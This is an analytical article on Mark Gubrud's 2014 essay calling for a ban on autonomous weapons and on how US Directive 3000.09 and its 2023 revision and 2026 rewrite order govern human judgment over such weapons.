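# Mark Gubrud's "Stopping killer robots" (2014) and Pentagon Directive 3000.09

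## The essay, its author and the campaign of 2012 to 2014

In January 2014 the physicist Mark Gubrud published *Stopping killer robots* in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine about nuclear weapons and other man-made dangers. He argued for an international ban on autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that, once switched on, can "select and engage targets" without further human involvement. This wording follows the US Department of Defense, which had issued Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems" (the Directive), on 21 November 2012. Gubrud accepted the Pentagon's definition but opposed its policy because he thought the Directive cleared the way for such weapons. Others in the same campaign read it as a moratorium.

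Under the Pentagon's definition, a gun that picks its own targets is autonomous even if a sailor is watching and could stop it, because the test is whether the weapon needs a person in order to proceed. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, uses a narrower definition. It sorts armed robots by the human's place in the decision "loop". An in-the-loop robot fires only on a human command, an on-the-loop robot fires by itself under an overseer who can override it, and an out-of-the-loop robot needs no human. The report uses "fully autonomous" for out-of-the-loop weapons and for on-the-loop weapons whose supervision is so limited that it hardly counts. The term therefore excludes a robot with an attentive overseer.

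### The law of war and the Geneva treaty

Much of the argument about these weapons draws on the law of war (also called international humanitarian law), the treaties and customs that govern conduct in armed conflict. The rule of distinction requires the parties to tell civilians from combatants "at all times" and to direct operations only against military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both rules are in Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and both seem to require judgment. Human Rights Watch argued, for example, that a soldier tells a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter by understanding what each intends, and that a robot could not do this.

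Under the Martens Clause, a provision from 1899 that later treaties repeat, custom, the principles of humanity and the public conscience still govern conduct that no treaty covers. A weapon that most people find abhorrent might violate the clause even though no rule names it.

The diplomacy takes place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty under which states have restricted or banned particular kinds of weapon, such as blinding lasers. The UN's Human Rights Council and General Assembly have also taken up autonomous weapons, but the political scientist Frank Sauer, in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (2016), calls the CCW the main venue.

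### Gubrud's record

Gubrud worked on the subject long before the campaign began. In 1988 he was an intern at the Federation of American Scientists in Washington, assigned to think up arms control for nanotechnology. That year a US Navy air defence system shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake. In *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?*, a 2016 guest article for IEEE Spectrum, Gubrud recalled that human error appeared to have played the deciding role, but that part of the problem was excessive reliance on complex automation under time pressure. One of his first proposals was a ban on machines making the decision to kill. The idea appealed to him because he knew most people would agree with it, and a limit that nearly everyone accepted might hinder a much wider arms race. When he began to talk about it, he wrote, "people would mostly stare".

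The 1988 date rests on his own word. Writing for The New Atlantis (2015), he listed two later proposals, in 2002 and 2004, and for the first of these there is an outside witness: E-International Relations' *The Peloponnesian War and Killer Robots* cites a 2002 paper in which Gubrud and the German physicist Jürgen Altmann called for a prohibition of autonomous "killer robots". So he was on record a decade before the Directive, whatever one makes of the earlier claim. (He also has a small place in the history of computing. Ben Goertzel, who made the term "artificial general intelligence" widely known, acknowledges in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that Gubrud had used it in a 1997 article on future technology and its risks.)

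Gubrud trained in experimental physics and received his doctorate from the University of Maryland in 2010. By 2013 he was a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security and a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a small group of academics that supplied the later campaign with several of its ideas.

### From Berlin to Geneva

Altmann, the roboticist Noel Sharkey and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Rob Sparrow founded ICRAC in Sheffield in September 2009. Its founding text, the *Mission Statement* (2009), proposed only that an international discussion "should consider" several measures, including a prohibition on armed autonomous systems.

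In October 2010, a workshop in Berlin went further. Its participants endorsed, by majority vote, what became known as the Berlin Statement. The statement declared it "unacceptable for machines to control, determine, or decide upon" the use of force in conflict, and held that at least one human being must be accountable for every such decision. Gubrud says he presented the first version, and in *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* (2012) he recalled offering the dictum "machines shall not decide to kill" as the core of a future treaty. Twenty-one people, including Gubrud, signed the final text. Participants disagreed about the details, ethics and strategy, and some could not sign because of the institutions they worked for.

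ICRAC's Berlin Statement was a broad arms control programme. Its signatories also wanted limits on the range, payload, numbers and endurance of remotely piloted drones, and a ban on robotic weapons in space. They addressed the military objection that a rule of human decision could make armed robots less effective in combat, particularly against each other, and said they would welcome that result. The same idea recurs throughout Gubrud's 2014 essay.

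*US killer robot policy: Full speed ahead* (2013), a *Bulletin* article by Gubrud that ICRAC reposted, describes how the Pentagon was meanwhile overcoming its own doubts about autonomous weapons. John Canning, a Navy scientist, remembered a meeting in 2003 at which senior Navy and Pentagon lawyers objected to such weapons. The lawyers assumed that robots could not comply with the law of war and did not think they could ever approve them. Canning's way around their objections was to let robots attack equipment, including other robots, but normally not people. In the spring of 2011 the department convened a group of officers and civilians to write a policy, and Ashton Carter, the deputy secretary of defense, signed the Directive eighteen months later. Gubrud called it the world's first openly declared national policy for killer robots.

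*Losing Humanity* had come out on 19 November 2012, and Human Rights Watch noted in its April 2013 statement on US policy that the Directive followed two days later. By Gubrud's dates, drafting had begun a year and a half earlier, so the report can at most have affected when the Pentagon published the Directive, even though the timing makes it look like a reply.

Human Rights Watch wanted a ban before anyone had the weapons, which some military and robotics experts thought might be 20 to 30 years away. It asked states to prohibit their development, production and use through a binding international instrument and national laws. Its reasons went beyond distinction and proportionality. It argued that robots have no compassion to restrain them, and that a dictator could turn them on a population without fear of mutiny. It also argued that leaders may go to war more readily if they risk no soldiers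 of their own, and that a court could not fairly punish anyone for an unlawful killing, because the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer would each have a defence and the robot could not suffer a penalty.

In April 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (the Campaign). *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, a post on the robotics news site Robohub, listed ICRAC as a leading member. It noted that the launch came a month before Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, was due to present a report on "lethal autonomous robotics" to the Human Rights Council. Heyns asked for a moratorium, which states could later lift, while Human Rights Watch asked for a permanent ban. A sceptical commentary from the Oxford Martin School, a University of Oxford research institute, compared the two demands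 and objected that it was by no means clear what a killer robot was. The objection was fair, and defining the term has remained a problem in the talks since.

The CCW's member states decided in November 2013 to hold talks on the subject, and the first round, an informal meeting of experts, took place in Geneva in May 2014. Gubrud's essay appeared between that decision and the first meeting. Ethik und Militär's *The need for a preemptive prohibition on fully autonomous weapons* (2014) reports that more than 270 scientists had signed a call for a ban and that the European Parliament passed a resolution in favour of one in February 2014. It adds that some four dozen governments had made statements but agreed only that somebody must address the issue.

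### The argument of the essay

Gubrud starts from the definition and a forecast that advances in computing, artificial intelligence and robotics may soon bring a vast expansion in the development and use of autonomous weapons. Public opinion runs strongly against them. His 2013 article cites a national poll from May 2013 in which American opponents outnumbered supporters by two to one, with strong opposition more common the closer people were to the military. Yet, he argues, many of the claims that propelled the Cold War have returned to justify a robotic arms race that is just beginning. His central argument is that autonomous weapons pose a great threat precisely because they could be militarily potent, and that for the same reason the major powers will not seriously consider a prohibition until civil society puts them under substantial pressure.

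Gubrud thinks the traditional law of war naturally accommodates demands that people keep control of force and answer for its use, and that human dignity and sovereignty be defended. He says these demands imply strict limits on autonomy. He argues that opponents of autonomous weapons should stress the danger to global peace and security, and should also say that the weapons offend against principles of humanity and the public conscience, which is the language of the Martens Clause.

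Gubrud expected human control to slip gradually. In a passage that John Payne linked to on Robohub on 9 January 2014, days after the essay appeared, he quotes the legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who foresaw the human role shifting by degrees from full command to partial command to oversight. Gubrud notes that militaries already use automated systems to plan campaigns and to pass on lethal commands, and that in some cases "humans march to orders generated by machines". He asks how humans can remain in control if machines later act with superhuman speed, and perhaps superhuman intelligence. His concern extends beyond robots shooting the wrong person to the possibility that an army could leave much of the thinking to machines even if humans still fired every weapon.

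In 2012, Human Rights Watch had argued from robots' inability to tell civilians from soldiers, an argument that weakens as machine perception improves. Gubrud's argument instead gets stronger as the technology advances, because better weapons make an arms race more dangerous. It is also harder to get governments to accept, since they are less willing to give up a useful weapon than a bad one, and Gubrud concedes this by calling for public pressure.

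### The companion texts

In 2013 Gubrud offered a talk with nearly the same title as the essay, *Stopping Killer Robots: Considerations for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*. Its abstract already combined a moral "red line" with the fear of a fast-paced arms race. Three other pieces give more detail on points the essay treats briefly.

The oldest is *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, which he posted on ICRAC's website on 19 November 2012, the same day as *Losing Humanity*. He offered it as a personal view that ICRAC had not endorsed. In it he defines control, responsibility, dignity and sovereignty, which appear together in one sentence of the 2014 essay's abstract. The principle of control is that any use of violent force must be the decision of a human being. Since the piece predates the Directive by two days, it contains nothing about Pentagon policy.

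Gubrud's 2012 argument is slightly at odds with his 2014 essay. In 2012 he wrote that "we cannot derive our opposition" from just war theory or the codes of humanitarian law, and that a new threat needed new principles. He spent several paragraphs showing how a defender of autonomous weapons might satisfy distinction and proportionality. For instance, a commander who knows a machine's limits could accept the risk of a mistake, much as commanders do with human troops. By 2014 he was writing that the demand for human control fits naturally into the law of war. Both can be true, because a new rule may fit existing law without following from it. But his emphasis had shifted towards the kind of argument that diplomats in Geneva could use.

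*US killer robot policy: Full speed ahead*, which the 2014 essay cites, contains Gubrud's detailed reading of the Directive's approval procedure, waiver and definitions. Readers need it to test his claim about Pentagon policy. The article came out on Friday 20 September 2013, and readers of the technology site Slashdot were discussing it the same day. The following Monday, the *New York Times* reported that the US military "lags" in unmanned ground vehicles, which many took as a rebuttal. Gubrud replied in a comment to The New Atlantis that the facts did not conflict. Ground robots trailed aircraft because moving over terrain is technically difficult, as he explained on ICRAC's site (2013), and their slow progress has no bearing on what a policy permits.

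The last of the three, *Killer robots in Plato's Cave*, appeared in the *Bulletin* in April 2015 as states gathered for their second meeting in Geneva. Gubrud (2015) calls the Directive's definition of an autonomous weapon "actually quite helpful" but criticizes its category of semi-autonomous weapons, which are intended to engage only targets or target groups that a human operator has selected. He would instead call a weapon autonomous whenever it operates without further human intervention, even if it is doing just what its user wanted. He accepts that many homing missiles already in service are autonomous by this test. A treaty would therefore have to list the kinds of weapon it exempts. A ban based on the 2014 essay's opening definition would also need some exemptions of this kind, because it would otherwise cover weapons that no major military is going to give up.

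By Gubrud's account, Paul Scharre, a principal author of the 2012 Directive, and the political scientist Michael Horowitz proposed a new definition of the semi-autonomous weapon after a series of exchanges with him. In their version, a human must have "decided" that the targets are to be engaged, whereas the Directive refers to targets a human has "selected". The new wording had no official standing, and Gubrud thought it clarified very little.

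## Does Directive 3000.09 permit or restrain autonomous weapons?

Gubrud and Human Rights Watch drew nearly opposite conclusions from the fifteen-page directive. Their dispute is about a few paragraphs that set which weapons go through ordinary approval and which need approval from top Pentagon officials.

### The text of 2012

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) applies to the armed services and the rest of the department, at every stage from design to combat. It does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unguided munitions or unarmed drones. Designers of the weapons it covers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase the glossary does not define.

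Paragraph 4.c lists three uses that need only the department's normal procurement approval:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons may apply any kind of force, lethal or not.
2. Autonomous weapons under human supervision may defend a staffed base, or a ship, aircraft or vehicle with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks. They may not select humans as targets.
3. Autonomous weapons, even unsupervised ones, may use non-lethal and non-kinetic force against equipment. (Kinetic force works by physical impact, as bullets and bombs do.)

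Any other use falls under paragraph 4.d, which requires the under secretaries of defense for policy and for acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Before development, they must ensure that the design allows for human judgment, that there are safeguards against failure and tampering, and that a testing plan and a preliminary legal review exist. The weapon must also finish an engagement in the time its commander intends, or else break off or request human input. Before fielding, the officials need test results from realistic conditions, including "possible adversary actions", along with trained operators, understandable controls and a full legal review.

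If there is an "urgent military operational need", these officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive any of the requirements except the legal review.

The Navy's Phalanx gun, for example, shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor watches. It is autonomous by the Pentagon's definition, but it needs only ordinary approval because it defends a crewed ship against sudden attack. The Navy would need senior review to let the gun select people in small boats as targets and, under the 2012 text, to put it on a ship with no crew. It is less clear whether the gun would need senior review to fire on manned aircraft, though presumably the target is the aircraft and not the pilot.

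An unsupervised jammer that finds and jams enemy radars also needs only ordinary approval, because it harms only equipment and uses no kinetic force. The exemption doesn't cover everything the glossary defines as "electronic attack". That definition includes anti-radiation weapons, but a missile that chose its own radar targets and blew them up would be using kinetic force and would need senior review.

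A drone that chooses people to shoot fits none of the three exemptions. Its makers need the officials' approval twice, or a waiver, and the directive doesn't prevent the officials from agreeing. The makers could also redesign the drone so that an operator selects each person. It would then count as semi-autonomous and need no senior approval, even if software found the possible targets, ranked them, tracked them and timed the shot.

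Even on this easier route, engineers must design semi-autonomous weapons for unmanned platforms so that they do not select and engage new targets when communications degrade or fail. The weapons may still strike a target that an authorised operator had already selected. A separate clause makes regional commanders responsible for ensuring that nobody modifies a weapon in the field to do something that requires approval through senior review.

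### Moratorium, permission or test

In its April 2013 *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, Human Rights Watch called the policy "in effect a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons", subject to certain waivers. On this reading the directive restrains by default, because an unsupervised weapon may use only non-lethal force, and only against equipment, unless top officials decide otherwise. Human Rights Watch also doubted that anyone could pass the required tests, because it is hard to recreate a real battlefield with an enemy who adapts. Officials might therefore never be able to approve a lethal system. It added that the Defense Department had said it did not intend to pursue such weapons in the near future.

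Human Rights Watch knew the directive was a weak restraint. It pointed out that the directive does not define "urgent need" or cover the Central Intelligence Agency, and that exports are possible. It wanted the US government to turn the policy into a permanent ban.

The directive's text does not support reading it as a moratorium. Paragraph 4.c.3 lists a use that can skip senior review and prohibits nothing. Human Rights Watch read "may be used" as "may only be used", and then had to describe paragraph 4.d as a waiver. But 4.d is the normal procedure for lethal autonomous weapons, and the only real waiver is in an annex. A moratorium suspends an activity until some date or decision, whereas 4.d would have let a military service apply for approval the day after Carter signed the directive.

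The Directive's expiry clause was routine, though some readers took it as a ten-year moratorium for debate about ethics. The department had to reissue, cancel or recertify the Directive within five years, or it would lapse on 21 November 2022. The clause cites the department's general instruction on directives, and in Gubrud's 2013 article on ICRAC's site a Pentagon spokesman confirms that the date was standard and that the policy was "not a moratorium on anything". Expiry would have weakened restraint, because the duty of senior review would have lapsed with the rest of the Directive. The department reissued the Directive two months after the expiry date and cancelled the 2012 version, which suggests that it regarded the old text as still in force.

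Gubrud had not begun with the view he is known for. Writing six days after Carter signed, Gubrud (2012), in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, thought the policy looked at first like "a stony rejection" of the campaigners' demands, but then found "a more complicated picture". He approved of classing supervised weapons as autonomous, which he called conservative and good. He summed up the policy as "Let the machines target other machines; Let men target men", and saw in it some sensitivity about robots that target humans. He also noticed how well it protected the Pentagon in argument. Commanders would carry the legal responsibility, which blunted the objection that robots cannot obey the law of war, and officials could truthfully deny having approved any killer robot. Weapons that attack people could still win approval, and because the department had written guidelines for that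 case, he inferred that approval "would not be extraordinary". (He counted three under secretaries among the approvers. The text names two.)

By September 2013, Gubrud no longer mentioned the sensitivity. He argued that the Directive draws a line at machines that target people or use kinetic force, but "neither states nor implies that this line should not be crossed". The conditions for crossing it seemed to him not much stricter than those for any new weapon.

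Gubrud's larger claim was that the Directive overrode resistance to autonomous weapons within the Pentagon. He thought it gave officials a way to approve these weapons and showed contractors that the Pentagon was serious about them. The defence analyst Barry Watts had described "a cultural disinclination" in the military to hand attack decisions to software. In the mid-2000s Lockheed Martin had worked on small missiles that would search an area and attack tanks, radars or people they recognised, but the programmes ended amid legal, ethical and technical questions. In a 2012 report, the Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, complained of "material obstacles" inside the department to the acceptance of autonomy. Carter had commissioned the report, and he signed the Directive later that year.

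Gubrud reads the Directive's text correctly. Whether the Directive loosened or tightened control depends on what would have happened without it. If Pentagon lawyers were never going to approve a lethal autonomous weapon, as Canning recalled from 2003, the Directive loosened control by defining a route to approval. But it tightened control if the department had no settled rule, because it required three of the department's most senior officials to sign twice. Gubrud's evidence of resistance and Carter's part in both documents make the first account plausible, but this evidence is circumstantial. Gubrud's claim about the signal to industry was a prediction.

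Gubrud's phrase "without delay" goes too far even as a description of the text. He also passes over the rule on lost communications in his 2013 article, though it is the clause that counts most against him. Advocates of autonomy had long argued that an enemy would jam the radio links of remotely operated weapons, so full autonomy would be needed as a fallback. Gubrud himself cites a retired Army officer, T. K. Adams, who made this case in 2001. The Directive ruled out that fallback for any weapon that went through ordinary approval. A drone that kept hunting for targets after losing contact with its operator would have to go to senior review. However, the rule did not restrict a weapon whose makers openly sought approval for full autonomy.

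People in and around the Pentagon describe the Directive as a test that weapons have to pass. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the Directive requires an "incredibly rigorous" senior review of any proposed autonomous weapon, unless an exemption applies, but does not ban such weapons or require a "human in the loop". Horowitz, who worked with Scharre on the definition that Gubrud disliked and later ran the Pentagon office in charge of the Directive, takes a similar view. In DefenseScoop (2023), a department spokesperson said the Directive is meant to ensure that the Pentagon can develop and field autonomous weapons safely, responsibly and lawfully if it needs to.

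That statement of purpose supports most of what Gubrud said about the text, since it assumes that the Pentagon may field the weapons. He and the defenders disagree about how hard the review is to pass, and about whether careful procedure answers his objection. The clauses partly support the defenders, because they set many conditions and some are demanding, such as testing against an adversary who reacts. But much depends on how the approving officials interpret words like "appropriate" and "sufficient", and outsiders can judge the rigour of a review only if they learn how actual weapons have fared.

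### The record of reviews, and the 2023 version

As of 2019, seven years into a policy described as "full speed ahead", the Directive had not yet required any weapon to go through senior review, according to a Pentagon spokesperson quoted by the defence news site Breaking Defense.

This seems to support Human Rights Watch, whose claim was about the Directive's effect as much as its wording. But as Breaking Defense pointed out, either no proposed weapon had the traits that trigger a review, or any that did had received a waiver. Gubrud's 2013 article suggests that developers might not have proposed such weapons because they could do most of what they wanted with weapons classed as semi-autonomous. The lack of known reviews is therefore consistent with the Directive restraining developers, but also with its review being easy to avoid. When the department reissued the Directive in January 2023,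 Breaking Defense still could not tell whether any weapon had been through the process. That autumn the Pentagon told DefenseScoop that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

Congress has since asked for more information about waivers, in a section of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 headed "Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09". According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws, the section amends a provision of the previous year's act and brings in legal reviews of lethal autonomous weapons. Lawmakers may therefore learn of waivers that are not made public.

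Horowitz led the 2023 revision and told the trade publication Inside Defense that it was "not a major policy change". The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) does keep the earlier structure. Its definition of an autonomous weapon is the same, except that "human operator" becomes "operator", which the glossary defines as a person. It still requires human judgment without defining the standard, and it still requires senior approval at both the development and fielding stages. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs replaces the chairman in that process, and different under secretaries handle the two stages. A new working group prepares the papers for these officials, but Horowitz told Breaking Defense that senior officials would still be "making the call".

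Several of the smaller changes tighten the policy:

- An operator may select a "specific target group", and the text now defines this as something like a particular formation of tanks. A model of tank does not qualify. Gubrud had asked in 2013 how the Pentagon would classify a missile sent to search a wide area for generic targets, and under the new wording it is autonomous.
- A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs senior review, unless an exemption covers its autonomous use. So does an approved weapon after a substantial change to its algorithms, targets or setting.
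- Programme staff should document why a weapon is exempt.
- Weapons that use artificial intelligence must conform to the department's ethical principles for AI, and the expiry clause has gone.

Other changes loosen the directive. Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, such as a Phalanx-type gun on a crewless ship, now need only ordinary approval, not senior review. Any one of four officials may request a waiver, whereas the earlier wording seemed to require three to act together. A waiver can now expressly cover the approvals, and the legal review is no longer exempt from it, although another paragraph still orders legal reviews for all such weapons. The glossary also defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives".

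The revised directive omits the sentence on lost communications. Much of its effect remains, because a semi-autonomous weapon needs senior review if it has any mode in which it is "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system", and a drone built to hunt alone after losing contact has such a mode. But the directive no longer specifies how the weapon must behave when the link fails, and the need for review depends on what the weapon's makers intend.

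### The 2026 order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gives the secretary of war (the administration's name for the secretary of defense) 90 days to issue an update to the Directive and requires a review every year after that. The memorandum does not identify a clause to change. The update is to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It must also fit a wider policy that includes both "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and making AI reliable and controllable. An official could cite the memorandum in support of a lighter review or a stricter one.

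The order followed a dispute on the same subject. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took coercive action in February and March against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop contractual safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, expected the Pentagon to loosen the directive. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dated 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would protect American troops and foreign civilians if an update sped up fielding, shortened testing or curtailed human judgment. He also raised a concern unusual in this debate, that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing the wrong people so that the host country would close its bases or airspace to American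 forces. He asked six questions in all and requested answers by 26 June.

He had heard nothing when he spoke the following week to the Washington news site NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A defence official told NOTUS that, under the Directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". Neither version of the Directive contains the phrase "in the loop", and both describe weapons that need no operator after activation. Horowitz, by then out of government, was less worried than Gallego about an update because he trusted the military to want weapons that work. He thought Congress should write into law the human role in decisions about force.

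The 90 days ended on 3 September. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, discussed what it should contain. A search in early December found no revised directive, no news report of one, and no report that the department had missed its deadline. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued a revision without publishing it, although it cleared both earlier versions for public release. The 2023 version is the latest available.

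Meanwhile, the department is organising to acquire many more autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes plans for a four-star headquarters that would "rapidly build and sustain" unmanned forces and start work by October 2027. If it succeeds, senior reviewers could face many more applications than in the Directive's first seven years. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, covers an October report by a congressional watchdog, which found that weapons and other projects do not always closely follow the Pentagon's AI guidelines. Those guidelines are separate from the Directive, but the Directive's 2023 version makes following the department's responsible-AI strategy a condition of approval.

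The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June that would write the 2023 review procedure into law and specify some of what human judgment involves, the Arms Control Association reports. Operators would need to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the department would have to record failures and near misses. The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. As of mid-June the bill had not reached the Senate floor. If it passed, it would address a weakness that Human Rights Watch identified in 2013, that the department can rewrite or cancel its own directive whenever it likes.

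## What counts as human control of a weapon

Officials who review a weapon under the Directive ask, among other things, whether it will do what its commander intends. Gubrud would object to an autonomous weapon even if it always did, because he holds that a person must make the decision to use force. He worked this out most fully in *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, where Gubrud divides the idea into four overlapping principles:

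- Human control: a human being must decide to begin any violence, lethal or not, against a person's body or to oppose a person's will. This holds even if the target is a machine, because Gubrud did not want robots fighting other robots "as a proxy for our conflicts".
- Human responsibility: at least one person, and preferably exactly one, must answer for each decision to use force "against a particular person or object at a particular time and place".
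- Human dignity: no machine may decide to kill, hurt or threaten a person, or govern people's lives by the threat of force. Gubrud calls this a human right, and it would apply to policing as well as war.
- Human sovereignty: humanity must keep the ability to control its own conflicts, which Gubrud feared it would lose by handing them over to machines.

Gubrud's 2014 essay draws a red line at the point where a machine "pulls the trigger". This is easier to explain than the 2012 principle but covers less, because the principle also forbids machines to determine the use of force by narrowing a person's options. If software picks three houses out of a city and an officer chooses which one to bomb, a human has pulled the trigger, but this is still unacceptable under the 2012 wording because the software has already ruled out every other house.

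His argument for a fixed line runs roughly as follows:

1. Human control erodes through small redefinitions. A policy may require a person to select each target, and officials can later let "selecting" mean approving a computer's suggestion, or describing a target hours before the weapon finds it.
2. Programming a weapon in advance is not deciding on each attack. A commander cannot fully anticipate the circumstances, so accepting responsibility beforehand is "a mere pretense of responsibility", even if the commander confines the weapon to a certain area and period.
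3. Therefore only a fixed line will hold, and it should require a human decision for each use of force.

The first premise is a prediction, and the record since then is mixed. In 2023 the Pentagon made its definition of a target group stricter, the opposite of what Gubrud expected. Gubrud himself raises an objection to the second premise, that commanders cannot foresee everything their soldiers will do either. His principles offer a reply, since a soldier is another human being who decides and can be held responsible for the decision. This reply works less well for landmines, which armies have long used although nobody decides when they go off.

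### Three standards

The US government's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment". Tan notes that in 2016 the US mission to the United Nations described the phrase as deliberately vague, because the right level changes with the weapon's operating environment. Campaigners prefer "meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch uses it in arguing for a treaty, and *ICRAC Releases New Report on Meaningful Human Control* (Asaro, 2019) announced a paper by Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini on what makes control "meaningful", written for the August 2019 talks in Geneva. Campaigners are not the only ones to use the phrase, and *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* cites a 2015 primer on it by Horowitz and Scharre.

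Tan finds the two phrases equally ambiguous, but "meaningful control" implies that a person must have some real control over the weapon, however hard it is to say how much. By contrast, the "appropriate" level of judgment about an individual target could be none, if someone exercised enough judgment when designing the weapon or planning the mission. Gubrud's principle is stricter than either, because it requires a separate human decision for every use of force. He also uses the campaigners' phrase, but adds that control is not meaningful if operators "just approve machine decisions and avoid accountability".

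### Hard cases

The Directive's definitions depend on the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets, not on how sophisticated the weapon is, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) points out. A crude weapon can therefore be autonomous and a very capable one semi-autonomous. The classification depends largely on what an operator must do to "select" a target, but the 2012 Directive defines selection only as the determination that a target "is to be engaged". In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) asked whether the operator has to move a cursor over the target or can just say "Go" if there is only one candidate, and whether a conscious decision would be enough if the operator used a brain-computer interface.

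The Low Cost Autonomous Attack System was a small loitering missile that the US military cancelled in 2005. It would have attacked whatever it classified as a target, such as a tank. No person would have selected the particular tank, so the missile was autonomous by anyone's definition.

The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile is harder. Gubrud (2015) describes its flight from a promotional video by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, so the real missile may do less than this:

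1. Before launch, people decide which enemy ship to attack, give the missile a description of it, and fire.
2. In flight, the missile's computer changes the route to avoid unexpected threats.
3. The missile searches for the enemy fleet, possibly in contact with other missiles but not with any person.
4. As it approaches a ship, it collects radar and infrared signals. The computer compares them with a database and gives the ship a score. If the score passes a threshold that people set beforehand, the computer treats the ship as the target.
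5. The computer plans a final approach to get past the ship's defences, and the missile strikes.

People make the decisions in the first step and set the threshold for the fourth, and the computer makes all the other decisions. In December 2013 Gubrud asked officials at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, whether this was an autonomous weapon, and got no answer. John Markoff of the *New York Times* later confirmed that the Pentagon classified it as semi-autonomous.

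Gubrud observes that the threshold can never be set at complete certainty, because the missile would then never hit anything. Suppose, as an invented example, that the missile has a 95% chance of correctly matching the one enemy ship among ten, and a 2% chance of wrongly matching each of the other nine. The expected number of correct matches is 0.95, and the expected number of wrong ones is 9 × 0.02 = 0.18. About 16% of the expected matches (0.18 out of 1.13) are therefore wrong, even though the chance of wrongly matching any one of the other ships is only 2%. With forty other ships, the share rises to nearly half. A stricter threshold might cut the two chances to 80% and 0.5%. With nine other ships, only about 5% of matches would then be wrong, but the missile would fail to match its target one time in five.

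A missile that compared all the scores before choosing should do better than these figures. But the figures support Gubrud's second premise in one respect, because the officer who launches the missile may know its error rate per ship without knowing how many ships it will meet. They don't show that a person would do better at the fourth step. People misidentify targets too, as the US Navy did when it shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988.

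The remaining two cases support opposite conclusions about whether a human's choice of target is enough to make a weapon semi-autonomous. The Wren, a German torpedo of the Second World War, homed on the noise of a ship's propeller. A crew chose the ship to fire at, and the torpedo then steered itself. If it was autonomous, then autonomous weapons are more than eighty years old and hardly a new danger. Gubrud's counterexample is the robot assassin in the film *The Terminator*. He argues that if a weapon is semi-autonomous whenever a human has chosen its target, even the Terminator might qualify, "provided it wasn't taking its orders from an evil computer". In the film it has a woman's name but no picture, so it starts killing the women of that name in the telephone book. The stricter 2023 wording would not obviously exclude the Terminator, because it limits which groups an operator may select,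 and the Terminator is after one individual.

### Scharre and Horowitz's reply

Scharre and Horowitz wanted to "focus on the decision the human is making". As Gubrud quotes them, they would not call anything the weapon does a "decision", since that could raise "murky issues of machine intelligence and free will". On this view, someone who decides to sink a particular ship has made the decision that matters, and the missile only carries it out. They also thought that a definition that includes the Wren is too broad. If such weapons have existed since the Wren, they wrote, the whole discussion is "a lot of fuss for nothing".

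Gubrud argued that machines do make decisions, as a matter of both engineering and common sense. Some of these decisions are clear-cut, while others involve uncertainty, software bugs or an enemy's attempts to deceive the sensors. An officer can select a ship, but the missile can only aim at an image of one. If the image leads the missile to the wrong ship, it sinks one that nobody decided to sink. Gubrud therefore titled his article after Plato's cave, where prisoners mistake shadows for real things.

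Gubrud's only test for autonomy was whether a weapon operates without further human intervention, and he called this "autonomy without mystery". If the weapon does what its user wanted, he wrote, that "just means it hasn't malfunctioned (yet)". The anti-ship missile and the Wren are both autonomous by this test, but Gubrud said the fuss was about the future, not the past.

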